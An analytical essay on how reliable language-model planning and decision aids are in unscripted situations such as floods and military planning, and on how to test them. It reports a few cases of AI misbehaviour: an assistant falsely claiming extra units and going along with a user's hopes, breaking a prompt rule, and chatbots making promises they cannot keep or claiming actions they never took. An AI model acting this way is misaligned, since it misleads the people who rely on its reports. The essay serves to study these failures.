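| | Does the model receive the rules? | Can it try an action and see the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Formal planning puzzles | Yes, all of them | No |
| ARC-AGI-3 | No | Yes, at every turn |
| A convoy plan during a flood | Some, and some may be false | Rarely before trucks leave |

A model in an ARC-AGI-3 game can press a key to find out what it does, and some games let it undo the move. A wrong guess lowers its score. A dispatcher in a flood cannot send a truck onto a damaged bridge to learn its weight limit. The games also wait while the model thinks, but the river may keep rising while the dispatcher decides. ARC Prize itself says that the games, with their fixed mechanics and goals, do not represent the complexity of the real world.

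Games also report their own state accurately. In a separate test that let Astra write and run code, the model built small programs for individual games, including one that compared its predictions with what it observed. A mismatch in a game means the model's theory is wrong, but when a driver's message contradicts a plan during a flood, the theory, the database or the driver could be wrong.

The same models' results are much less impressive on tasks with missing or false information. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best planner in the comparison by Corrêa and colleagues, completed fewer than half of the ToolMaze tasks that contained silent errors, even when warned. Astra was among the models tested in MA-Bench, where the best model met 62 per cent of the experts' requirements. These scores have no human baseline and are on a different scale from the games, so they do not measure a drop in performance,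 but they show that near-perfect play in ARC-AGI-3 is a poor guide to how complete a model's advice will be.

Some decision aids, such as the Shanghai outbreak planner, resemble the games more closely because staff report back and ask for another plan. If the planner's stored actions allowed a small, safe test, such as sampling a few mosquitoes before closing a district, the ability to learn from feedback would be useful. COA-GPT offers no such opportunity because its orders cover an entire battle.

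### The models inside decision tools

The published tools ran on older models than those with the best scores. COA-GPT used GPT-4-Turbo and the Shanghai planner used DeepSeek-V3, neither of which appears in the planning comparison or the ARC-AGI-3 results above. GPT-4.1, a later model than GPT-4-Turbo, solved 20 of the 360 ordinary planning tasks and none when the tasks were disguised. The older evidence of brittleness is still relevant to tools that run on models of that generation.

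Upgrading can be easy when a tool uses a model rented from a company, since the developer may need to do little more than change the model's name and retest. It is harder for an organisation that must keep its data on its own machines. Corrêa and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1, an open model that such an organisation could run, needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. R1 also succeeded two fifths less often when the names changed.

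Cheaper models have improved as well. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports that the model scored 61.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier grid-puzzle benchmark, at four cents a task. But it lists no ARC-AGI-3 score, so an agency that chose the model for its price could not tell from these results how well the model discovers rules that nobody has written down.

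## What happens when people rely on these tools?

A decision aid leaves the final choice to a person, so a bad plan does harm only when someone acts on it. Smith (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, calls this the typical "safety valve" for a brittle tool. If the convoy planner schedules trucks to cross the single-lane bridge in both directions at once, a dispatcher who checks the times can correct the table. But the dispatcher must first notice the clash, and seeing the tool's plan may affect what they look at.

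Woods raised this problem in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), long before language models existed. He described a hypothetical expert system whose user types in the facts, receives a solution and can only accept or reject it. The user is responsible for the outcome but has no part in the reasoning. Woods feared that such users would end up either accepting every solution or rejecting every one. They might also lose the skill to recognise a bad solution, because they would seldom solve problems themselves. Researchers knew very little at the time about how well people filter someone else's answers. Woods returned to how people work with such machines in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine* (Roth, Bennett and Woods, 1987), and a later experiment with airline pilots tested what happens when the machine's suggestion is poor.

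### Pilots and a route between two storms

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots a program for rerouting aircraft already in flight. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each worked through the same four cases with one of three versions of the program, ten pilots to a version:

- **Sketching:** the pilot drew a route on a map, and the program calculated its fuel use and arrival time.
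- **Routes on request:** the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain, and ask for the shortest route within them.
- **Automatic suggestion:** the program also proposed a route as soon as the case opened.

In the third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the program suggested a poor route. It treated the weather forecast as certain and proposed an eastern route between two severe storms that could have merged. A western route was better.

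| Third case | Sketching | Routes on request | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned routes in more than one direction in detail | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Chose the program's eastern route | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The NASA report *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, states that one design led four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of route. This apparently refers to the 4 and the 1 in the last row. These numbers are too small to prove much. If the design made no difference, chance would produce a gap of three or more between those two groups about 30 per cent of the time. The later paper by Smith draws on 27 airline dispatchers as well as the 30 pilots, and reaches the same conclusion. A recommendation that arrives early can change how people assess the situation and judge the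 alternatives, and a poor one can lead them to a poor decision.

Nine of the ten pilots who received the automatic suggestion still put in the effort to work out routes in more than one direction. One of them sketched a western route, rejected it because the forecast showed moderate turbulence, and took the eastern route, but afterwards said he preferred the western one. A pilot who had only the sketching tool also chose the eastern route and later changed his mind, so people can make this mistake without an automatic suggestion.

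The first case shows more clearly how the program's help changed the pilots' thinking. Pilots who sketched had to build their route one leg at a time. To choose the leg that passed the storm, they zoomed in and saw how close it would take them, and they tended to choose a wider detour in case the forecast was wrong. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the program, 18 looked at it on the national map and concluded that it was fine. The route was reasonable, so nobody made an error, but most of these pilots had skipped the step where they would have considered the uncertainty in the forecast.

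Layton and colleagues regard "overreliance" as a shallow explanation because it suggests a fault in the pilot's attitude. The actual cause was that the program had removed a task that made pilots look closely. The researchers had made the same oversight. They knew the program ignored uncertainty in forecasts but did not foresee that this would matter in the first case.

The program's suggestions also helped pilots in the second case, though the same feature led some of them to choose badly in the next. Strong headwinds made a southern detour slower, and the program suggested going north. All ten pilots with the automatic suggestion went north, as did nine of the ten who could request a route. Four of the ten who sketched their own routes went south, which used about 3 per cent more fuel and took about 8 minutes longer. Three pilots in that group had never looked at the winds.

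### An assistant for guarding a site

Few trials have measured how people perform with a decision aid that definitely contains a language model. *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) reports one. CAE, which makes training simulators, ran the trial with Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory. Participants guarded a simulated site with a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle. When threats such as intruders and false alarms appeared on a map, participants sent one unit to identify each threat, then whatever was needed to resolve it.

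The assistant used three OpenAI models. o1 wrote a plan for the whole scenario before it began, o1-mini read the event log and suggested the next step within about ten seconds, and GPT-4o answered the participant's questions. Ten CAE employees with no military experience took part. Each completed four ten-minute runs, with and without the assistant, at low demand (five threats, one after another) and high demand (fourteen, some at the same time).

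| | Low demand, alone | Low demand, with assistant | High demand, alone | High demand, with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated | 100% | 96% | 83.6% | 67.1% |
| Threats resolved | 80% | 76% | 42.1% | 41.4% |
| Time spent looking at the simulation | 363 s | 269 s | 386 s | 312 s |

Under high demand, participants investigated about 9 of the 14 threats with the assistant and nearly 12 without it. This drop was statistically significant even after correction for multiple comparisons, so Price and colleagues understate it in their conclusion by describing performance as comparable across conditions. The number of threats resolved hardly changed, possibly because the site had only one unit of each kind, which limited how many threats anyone could resolve.

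Eye tracking suggests the assistant distracted people. They spent about a fifth of their time looking at its window, which showed dense text, and less time watching the map. But they hardly questioned its advice, typing an average of only one specific question per run. The trial can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of having more text to read, because in the runs without the assistant, its window stayed open but never changed. A third condition, in which the window showed routine messages of the same length, would have helped.

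The participants were also learning the simulator and the assistant at the same time, and the right response to most threats was to send a suitable unit and leave it there. An experienced commander with a harder problem might gain more from the advice or find the text just as distracting.

The researchers read the logs and judged most of the assistant's suggestions credible, but they did not measure accuracy. Some answers were plainly false. When asked whether it could send more armed units to a threat, the assistant replied, "Yes, we do have additional Armed Units available," although its prompt listed only one. It also placed the site's main entrance on the north side, where there was water, though at other times it correctly indicated that it lacked this information.

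The assistant also broke a rule in its prompt by sometimes revealing future events when participants asked about them. The developers had added the rule because the first model's input included the scenario's files, which listed every threat to come. Newer models seemed to follow the rule better, but a developer could avoid relying on the model to follow it by keeping the files out of its input. The interface did not give the assistant the units' positions, so it could not tell which unit was closest to a threat.

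The trial varied how busy people were but not how unfamiliar the situation was. The first model had the list of threats before the scenario started, so the trial did not test the assistant on unexpected events. The result is a reason for caution about giving busy people another window to watch, but it is not evidence that the assistant was brittle. It also doesn't show how often participants acted on a false answer. To measure that, researchers would need to plant known errors and count how many people followed them.

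### Planners compared with officers

Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, came closer to testing whether a planner works across different situations. They adapted AIP, a commercial AI platform from Palantir, to draft courses of action for a battalion. Unlike COA-GPT's developers, they fine-tuned the model, using military manuals and other documents. Senior military professionals then wrote realistic tactical scenarios for it.

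The planner showed promise in specific scenarios, but its outputs were inconsistent, it had trouble interpreting data, and it lacked good support for maps and other graphics. These mixed results would be expected from a brittle tool, but also from one whose answers vary at random. Running each scenario many times would distinguish the two, because a brittle tool would fail repeatedly on the same scenarios. The poor support for graphics is a fault of the interface and is little evidence of how well the model plans. Schroder and colleagues recommend caution in using commercial tools of this kind.

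Other work compares models with officers but doesn't give the officers the models' advice. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making*, Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis (2026) gave both groups the same ten battles with names, dates and places removed. To check that the models could not recall what had happened, the researchers asked them to identify each battle, and the models failed every time. This kind of comparison can show which group analyses a battle better, but not whether an officer would accept a model's bad analysis. The medical tests that gave altered questions only to models have the same limitation, since no clinician had to decide whether to follow the answer.

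### The Air Force's planning sprints

The most favourable results come from the US Air Force, which ran three experiments in 2025 called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software teams quickly built planning tools, and the Air Force compared the tools' plans with those of military staff. It claimed that AI made planning seven times faster in the first experiment without adding mistakes.

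The second, DASH-2, involved choosing weapons and aircraft to strike a set of targets. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. But Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the tools' plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as failing to account for which sensor suits the weather. He attributed them partly to the teams having only two weeks to build their tools.

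The official account is more positive. In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley reports that the software was about as accurate as people. The two accounts are compatible, because a tool can match people's error rate while making different kinds of errors. Henley adds that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent. That tool's failures therefore had a common cause, which its developers might have found with more testing.

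Two equally accurate tools can place different burdens on the person who checks their plans. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. A person reviewing one tool's solutions as they appeared would have about 0.6 seconds for each. If 30 per cent were invalid, about 90 plans for each problem would be bad. Commanders would have to rely on software to narrow the list, so the quality of that software would matter as much as the quality of the planning tool.

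DASH-3 followed in September 2025, with harder problems that involved space, cyber and electronic warfare as well as aircraft. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the plans people made. The tools took less than a minute and people about 19 minutes. The organisers reported no hallucinations. One participant, a lieutenant who was sceptical at first, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

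Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* reports several details that affect how to interpret the comparison. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the effort, told the outlet that the problems were deliberately outside the participants' normal training. Most participants knew air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no electronic warfare experience. They worked under time pressure with unclassified substitutes for their usual systems and data. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, which people tended to forget or misremember under stress.

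The tools received the same documents, but the developers of the best one first put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages into something their software could use. This is legitimate work, and any agency that adopted such a tool could do it too. However, the 97 per cent figure is for a tool that its developers had already fitted to the material. A dispatcher who hears about a temporary bridge at noon has no developer on hand to put the news into the right form.

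The 97 per cent is also the best score among several tools, while the 48 per cent describes people in general. Even if all the tools were equally good, one would score highest by luck. Luck can't plausibly explain a 49-point gap, but without the other tools' scores, an agency can't tell whether to expect anything close to 97 per cent from the tool it buys.

The general's example of a subtle error in DASH-2 involved weather, which the DASH series' simulator did not fully include. Staff announced effects such as a closed airfield themselves. The tools' high score in DASH-3 is therefore weak evidence that developers had fixed this kind of error.

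None of the four accounts establishes that the tools were language models. The articles on DASH-2 describe "algorithms", "software" and "AI-enabled microservices". In DASH-3, Ohlund mentioned the risk of using language models that had not learned military jargon, which suggests that some team used one or considered it. Neither account of that experiment identifies the technology behind the tool that scored 97 per cent, which could have been a conventional planning program, a language model or a combination. The DASH results show that software can outperform people at some kinds of planning, but they don't show how a prompted language model would have done.

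People can also be brittle. Trained staff produced valid plans less than half the time when the problems were unfamiliar. If a decision aid performs badly in a situation nobody anticipated, the person who is supposed to correct it may be performing badly too.

### Why a fluent mistake is hard to catch

Woods suggests analysing a person who checks a machine's answers in the same way as a detector. One property is sensitivity, the ability to tell bad answers from sound ones. The other is the threshold, the amount of evidence the person needs before rejecting an answer. In signal detection theory, the branch of statistics that deals with such problems, the best policy for a dispatcher is to question a plan when its warning signs are at least *β* times as likely in a bad plan as in a sound one, where

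β = [P(sound) / P(bad)] × [cost of questioning a sound plan / cost of accepting a bad one].

Suppose accepting a bad convoy plan is ten times as bad as questioning a sound one. Suppose also that how suspicious plans look follows a bell curve, and that bad plans look two standard deviations more suspicious than sound ones on average.

| Share of plans that are bad | Dispatcher's threshold suits a share of | Bad plans caught | Sound plans questioned | Bad plans accepted, per 100 plans |
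|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 75% | 9% | 1.2 |
| 1% | 1% | 44% | 2% | 0.6 |
| 30% | 30% | 96% | 39% | 1.3 |
| 30% | 1% | 44% | 2% | 16.7 |

When the share of bad plans the tool produces falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, a sensible dispatcher questions fewer plans and catches a smaller share of the bad ones. This is reasonable, not complacent, because fewer bad plans get through overall and the dispatcher wastes less time on sound ones.

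If a flood makes 30 per cent of the plans bad and the dispatcher keeps the threshold that worked on ordinary days, the dispatcher will accept about 17 bad plans for every 100 the tool produces. With a suitable threshold, the number would be just over one. A dispatcher who knows about the flood can become more suspicious, but an unannounced change, such as a collapsed bridge that the database lists as open, gives the dispatcher no reason to. A tool that is reliable on ordinary days and brittle on others therefore leads its users to trust it too much when its plans are most likely to be bad.

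Fluent writing makes this worse by lowering sensitivity. Woods asked whether users could rely on surface cues, such as an answer that looks odd for the type of problem. Such cues are scarce when a language model's bad plans look just like its good ones. If the lack of cues halved the average difference in suspicion between bad and good plans, from two standard deviations to one, a dispatcher for whom 5 per cent of plans were bad would catch 44 per cent of the bad ones instead of 75 per cent, even with the best threshold.

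Many errors are also hard to notice because they are omissions. The route that 18 pilots accepted at a glance looked reasonable on the national map, which didn't show what would happen if the storm moved. A plan that names the wrong sensor still looks complete. To find such an error, the reader has to think of a consideration that the plan doesn't mention, and a finished plan gives little reason to look for one.

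Asking the tool to explain itself is a natural but unreliable check, as the MedEinst tests and the experiments by Zhao and colleagues showed. Leading questions don't help much either. The CAE assistant made its false claim about armed units to a participant who wanted more of them, and Price and colleagues cite this as an example of models' tendency to support what the user seems to think. Someone who asks "Is the north bridge safe?" while hoping to use it may get the same kind of answer.

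A more dependable check is to work out a plan independently and compare the two, but this takes as long as planning without the tool. Woods quotes a 1984 complaint about circuit-layout software that would finish most of a design but leave five wires unconnected. The engineer didn't know why the program had placed the other parts where it did, so connecting those wires meant rethinking the whole problem. The staff in DASH-3 would have needed about 19 minutes to make an independent plan, which would have cancelled the time the tool saved.

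Comparing the tool's plan with one's own also helps only if one's own plan is good enough to expose the tool's mistakes. Suppose the tool's plans are valid 97 per cent of the time and the person's 48 per cent, as in DASH-3, and that their errors are independent. When only one of the two plans is valid, it will be the tool's about 35 times as often as the person's. Staff who always trusted their own plan would do far worse than staff who always accepted the tool's. If a new condition cut the tool's rate to 20 per cent and left theirs unchanged, their own plan would be the valid one in nearly four out of five such cases, but they could not tell this from the disagreement alone.

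## How can such a tool be tested and built for cases nobody scripted?

A dispatcher can judge how readily to question a tool's plans only with some idea of how often it fails on unusual days. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this. Suppose a convoy planner produces a good plan in 97 per cent of ordinary cases and 40 per cent of anomalies. If a share *a* of all cases are anomalies, its overall accuracy is

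0.97 × (1 − *a*) + 0.40 × *a*.

The planner scores 94 per cent and looks reliable when anomalies make up 5 per cent of cases, but its score falls to 80 per cent when a flood raises their share to 30 per cent.

Suppose a second planner gets 93 per cent of ordinary cases and 80 per cent of anomalies right. It would score 92 per cent in normal times and 89 per cent in the flood, so a test with few anomalies would rank it below the first planner. Testers should publish separate scores for ordinary cases and anomalies, so each buyer can work out the average for the conditions it expects.

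### Writing the test cases

Someone other than the prompt's writer should write the test cases. A developer who never thought of single-lane bridges will leave them out of both the prompt and the tests. Dispatchers, drivers and engineers could write cases from experience, ideally before they read the prompt.

Records of past use may contain few suitable cases. For *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) searched two large public chat logs for requests that ask a chatbot to do something later, such as send a reminder, but no candidate from either log passed their review. Just over half of their 293 test requests came from templates they wrote by hand.

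Each altered case needs its original for comparison, and each kind of change needs its own score.

| Kind of change | Original case | Altered case | Good response |
|---|---|---|---|
| New value | Every bridge can carry a loaded truck | One limit falls to 15 tonnes | Send loaded trucks over other bridges |
| New structure | Traffic crosses both ways | Repairs leave a single lane | Schedule crossings so that trucks never meet |
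| Anomaly | The north bridge is open, as listed | The listing is the same, but a driver writes that the road ends at the river | Question the listing before sending trucks |
| No feasible plan | Loaded trucks can reach every camp | All four limits fall to 15 tonnes | Report that no loaded truck can cross |

Pairing helps separate the effect of the change from the general difficulty of the case. Suppose that out of 60 pairs, the planner gets both versions right in 45 and both wrong in one. In 12 pairs it gets only the original right, and in two it gets only the altered version right. The 14 pairs with different results are the evidence about the change. If the change made no difference, they would split like coin tosses, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur only about 1.3 per cent of the time. (Statisticians call this McNemar's test.)

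Some test cases should have no feasible plan, so that testers can score refusals. In *Scaling LLM Planning*, Kang (2025) generated 2,296 small problems in which a model had to call services in the right order, and used a symbolic planner to check the answers. All the models had trouble recognising problems with no solution. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest overall score for valid plans, 77 per cent, largely because it was better at this. On solvable problems alone, the larger Llama 3.1 405B did best, with 85 per cent, so a buyer who tested only those would have chosen a different model.

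A tool that refuses everything would get full marks on the impossible cases, so testers also need to count how often it refuses feasible ones. Tang and colleagues report this figure alongside every failure rate.

Kang's software generated its problems by varying settings such as the number of available actions and how much they depended on one another. This method easily produces many cases with exact answers, but a generator varies only the settings its author listed. For example, it could produce thousands of new weight limits but never a truce that opens a bridge to one company's drivers.

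Test cases can also be wrong. Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, examined Planetarium, a benchmark for turning written planning problems into formal ones. Half of the problems in one of its three categories did not match the answer key. In the researchers' sample of 300 problems, 58 had this fault, so a perfect system would have scored 80.7 per cent.

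Once a developer adds a rule to fix a failed case, that case becomes part of the script. The final test therefore needs cases that the developer has never seen.

### How many cases are enough?

If a tool fails each case with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that it passes all *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that a clean record still allows, at 95 per cent confidence, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

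*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large.

| Independent cases, no failures | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a tool handles 60 anomalies without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 5 per cent. One failure in 60 raises that limit to 7.7 per cent. To establish the 5 per cent limit separately for new values, new structures and anomalies, a team needs at least 180 altered cases, plus their originals.

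Repeated runs of the same case don't count as independent cases. If a model tends to repeat its answers, as many did in the medical tests by Kim and colleagues, running 20 cases three times each gives 60 results but little more information than running each case once. Tang and colleagues collected 23,440 responses from four models in their main experiment, but they grouped the responses by request, giving 293 groups, to calculate their margins of error.

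The limit also applies only to anomalies of the kind sampled. Sixty tests with fallen bridges are no evidence of how the tool handles false fuel readings. A more varied set still covers only situations its writers thought of, so no sample size can put a limit on failures in situations that nobody imagined. Developers therefore also need designs that reduce the harm when such a situation arises.

### Interface remedies and model remedies

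Some remedies widen the interface, while others reduce the model's errors or catch them before a plan reaches the dispatcher.

| Remedy | Interface or model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| External checker | Model: catches errors in its plans | Someone must write down the constraints |
| Purposes stated along with rules | Interface: adds information | The model may make exceptions nobody wants |
| Options to ask, wait or decline | Interface: adds replies | Needless questions and refusals |
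| Abstention on unfamiliar cases | Model, once the interface allows it | Staff must plan those cases themselves |
| Tuning on more varied cases | Model | Training data and access to the weights |

### Checking plans against explicit constraints

A checker is software that tests a proposed plan against written constraints before a person sees it. For the convoy planner, it could compare each truck's weight with the weight limit of the bridge it would cross and look for trucks that would meet on a single lane. A computer can check all 66 pairs of trucks in a fraction of a second.

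Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, propose a loop based on this idea:

1. The language model proposes a plan.
2. Several checkers examine it. Hard checkers test correctness, including timing and the use of resources. Soft checkers judge qualities such as style, and some of these may be language models.
3. A controller combines the objections and sends them back to the model, which tries again.
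4. A plan leaves the loop only after it passes every hard checker.

With up to 15 rounds of feedback, success rates reached 82 per cent on block puzzles and 70 per cent on delivery puzzles. On block puzzles with disguised names, the rate was only about 10 per cent because the models had trouble proposing plausible plans, and a checker that can reject bad plans still depends on the model to propose a good one.

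These figures date from the GPT-4 era. The paper's claim that language models cannot plan on their own now looks too strong, since Gemini 3.1 Pro has solved most of its disguised planning tasks without a checker. There is still a good case for a checker, because a correctly written one with accurate data can guarantee that a particular plan obeys the weight limits, and even a model that is usually right cannot.

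The guarantee covers only the constraints someone has written down, so a checker with no rule about opposing traffic would miss a clash on the single lane.

Having the language model write the constraints from a description of the problem can save work, and a conventional solver can then find the answer. Vaccarino and colleagues studied what goes wrong with this method. The solver reports grammatical errors, which the model can then correct. But if the model omits a constraint, the solver usually runs normally and solves the wrong problem, with no error message to prompt a correction.

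Across four models and five benchmarks, asking the model to review its own work introduced errors into 11.8 per cent of the specifications that had been correct. Vaccarino and colleagues replaced self-review with fixed checks. Some detect inconsistent types or names, some run extra solver tests to find conflicting requirements, and others compare the specification with the problem's text, for example by counting the objects in each. The model rewrites the faulty part, and the software rejects the rewrite unless it reduces the errors found.

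This method spoiled only 1.3 per cent of correct specifications. It raised accuracy by 12.9 percentage points over no repair, while self-review raised it by about 4. The fixed checks would probably catch a specification that contained eleven trucks when the dispatcher had mentioned twelve. They would be less likely to catch a missing rule about opposing traffic, because no simple count would reveal it.

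How well the translation step works also depends heavily on the model. In Kang's tests, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B always produced a complete and valid structured version of the problem, while three other models failed more than 90 per cent of the time.

External planners also take time. *SokoBench* (2026) describes tests on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, in which models could use planning software and a description of the rules that people had written and verified. Models were considerably slower with these tools than alone, which matters when a decision is urgent, as in a flood.

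A person can help when the solver finds no plan. *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (2026) describes a planning assistant for manufacturing steps such as transport and drilling. After someone approves a change to the problem, the assistant plans again. It found a plan every time in five test cases of this kind, each repeated five times. This is encouraging, but five cases without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 45 per cent.

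### Purposes, questions and delays

Stating a rule's purpose gives the model information it can use when the rule doesn't fit the case. If the convoy planner's prompt explained that the 18-tonne rule protects the bridges, the model could make an exception for the light truck carrying medicine. But the model might also decide that a 15.5-tonne truck was close enough to a 15-tonne limit.

A safer instruction would let the model suggest an exception to the dispatcher but not put it in the schedule. The argument for stating purposes rests more on reasoning like this than on measurements, so developers should test it, for example with pairs of cases in which an exception is justified in one and dangerous in the other.

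Tang and colleagues tested a related remedy: telling models facts about their own limits. For example, a chatbot that runs only when the user writes cannot keep a promise such as "I'll remind you tomorrow". They tested four open models, with 8 to 14 billion weights each, without giving them tools or telling them about this limit. In 45.9 per cent of responses, the models made a promise they could not keep or falsely claimed to have done something.

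A short paragraph about the limits cut these failures nearly in half when the models had no way to do what the user asked. It made no difference when they had a scheduling tool, and models often promised a reminder without calling the tool to set it. A firmer instruction to call the tool or say no removed most failures but caused the most refusals of feasible requests. Adding software that checked each reply and had the model rewrite faulty ones removed even more failures, with fewer needless refusals.

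When it had no tools, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4 per cent of responses. It avoided failure mainly by declining or asking a question. It also judged all the responses, including its own. But it too sometimes made a promise without calling the necessary tool. A developer who adds a "wait" option to the convoy planner should expect the same problem. An order to hold the trucks and check the bridge again at noon works only if the harness runs the model at noon or reminds the dispatcher to do so.

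The tool's questions to the user need similar care. In Kang's problems, a plan can include asking the user for missing information, but the plan is invalid if the user can't supply that information. A dispatcher may know which drivers are on duty but not how much weight a cracked bridge can bear. Sometimes the harness can find the answer itself. For example, the robot system by Guo and colleagues can search the rest of a table before it reports that an object is missing.

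### Can a model tell when it will fail?

An option to decline is most useful if the model can predict which cases it will get wrong. Suppose a good plan is worth 1, a bad plan 0, and a refusal some value *c* in between. The model should then attempt a case only if its chance of success is greater than *c*.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their own chances of success. Some agents that succeeded 22 per cent of the time predicted a success rate of 77 per cent. If *c* were 0.5, an agent that relied on this prediction would attempt the tasks and earn 0.22 on average, instead of the 0.5 it would have earned by declining them.

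In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), all the models tested were also overconfident. They overestimated their chances of success, but their decisions about whether to attempt a task were roughly rational given those estimates. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. Giving models examples of their own failures in the prompt improved some models' decisions but not others'.

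Most of the models could still predict success better than chance, so a developer can correct their estimates and use them. If tests show that only half the cases a model rates at 90 per cent succeed, the harness can treat "90 per cent" as 50. But a correction based on ordinary cases may not hold for unscripted ones, because a model may be most overconfident when a new case looks familiar.

The timing and wording of the question may also matter. Agents tended to distinguish likely successes from failures better before they started a task than when they reviewed the result, though the difference was not always significant. Asking them to look for bugs produced the most accurate probability estimates. A dispatcher may therefore learn more by asking the tool to find faults in a plan than by asking whether the plan is right.

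*AbstentionBench* suggests that better reasoning may not solve the problem by itself. Its questions include how much of a drug to give a dog when the prescription is per kilogram and the dog's weight is not given. Training models to reason made them decline such questions 24 per cent less often on average, and larger models were hardly better than small ones. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models showed internal signs of recognising an unsolvable problem but failed to say so.

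A prompt describing when to decline helped the models tested in AbstentionBench, which were of the GPT-4o and o1 generation, decline when they should without making them decline many more answerable questions. The low failure rate of GPT-6.1 Sol suggests that newer models may decline more readily, but it is easier for a model to recognise that it has no tools than for a planner to recognise that a case is subtly unfamiliar.

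Even imperfect abstention could be useful. Suppose the first convoy planner, with its scores of 97 and 40 per cent, declined 60 per cent of the cases it would get wrong and 5 per cent of those it would get right. During the flood, 100 cases would produce about 76 good plans, 8 bad ones and 16 refusals, instead of 80 good plans and 20 bad ones. But the dispatcher would have to plan the 16 refused cases by hand on one of the busiest days of the year.

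### Training on more varied cases

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, which can encourage guessing. If only correct answers earn a reward, even a guess that is probably wrong has a higher expected reward than a refusal. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore gave refusals a reward between the rewards for correct and wrong answers.

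The simplest version of this could fail badly. In a maze with an easy safe exit, a small network learned always to take the exit when the reward for doing so was 0.3 or more. Once nearly every attempt ends the same way, standard training has few differences from which to learn, so the network can get stuck. The revised method, GracefulRL, maximises

(1 − *c*) × log P(success) + *c* × log(1 − P(error)).

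The first logarithm falls without limit as success becomes less likely, so the training continues to push the model to attempt the task.

Arora and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion weights this way and tested it on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. When they told it to be careful instead of always answering, its error rate fell from 79.1 to 8.9 per cent, and its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. Assuming the model had answered every question before, it now declined about 73 per cent of them, and the share of its answers that were correct rose from about a fifth to about two thirds.

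Some of this caution carried over to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, the model scored 0.677 and a standard model of similar size scored 0.590, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and needless refusals. In the game Minesweeper, a reward for avoiding mines without finishing the board raised the success rate from 67.4 to 77.4 per cent and cut errors from 17.0 to 6.0 per cent, so caution does not always reduce success. Arora and colleagues did not test long tasks or coding agents.

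*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes agents trained to predict their own failures, with rewards for confidence estimates that matched the eventual result. They learned to identify earlier which tasks they would fail, but not to tell which attempts at the same task would fail. The clearest results come from two simulated text environments, and a test in a third was inconclusive.

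*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) argues that fine-tuning on planning problems turns planning into a form of retrieval from memory. This is a risk with narrow training, but Raventós and colleagues found that small networks moved towards a general method when trained on enough different tasks. A developer can check for memorisation by leaving one kind of case out of training and then testing the model on it.

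Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *TrajAD* with a model that reviews other agents' work. They took more than 30,000 successful runs and made a faulty copy of each by inserting an error, a needless detour or a failure to stop. After training on mathematics, reasoning, coding and web tasks, the reviewer scored 83.1 out of 100 at detecting faults in simulated physical tasks, which it had not seen in training. The same model scored 70.9 without this training, and only slightly higher, 83.8, when its training included physical tasks. The reviewer was worse at finding the exact step that went wrong, succeeding in 38 per cent of cases, compared with 53 per cent when its training included physical tasks.

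The reviewer had not seen the physical tasks before, but it had been trained on the same kinds of fault. A language model had also written the rest of each faulty run, so the reviewer may have learned to recognise signs of the model's writing. A stricter test would leave one kind of fault out of training. For example, the convoy planner's developer could train a reviewer without any false reports, then test whether it flags a database entry that still lists a fallen bridge as open.
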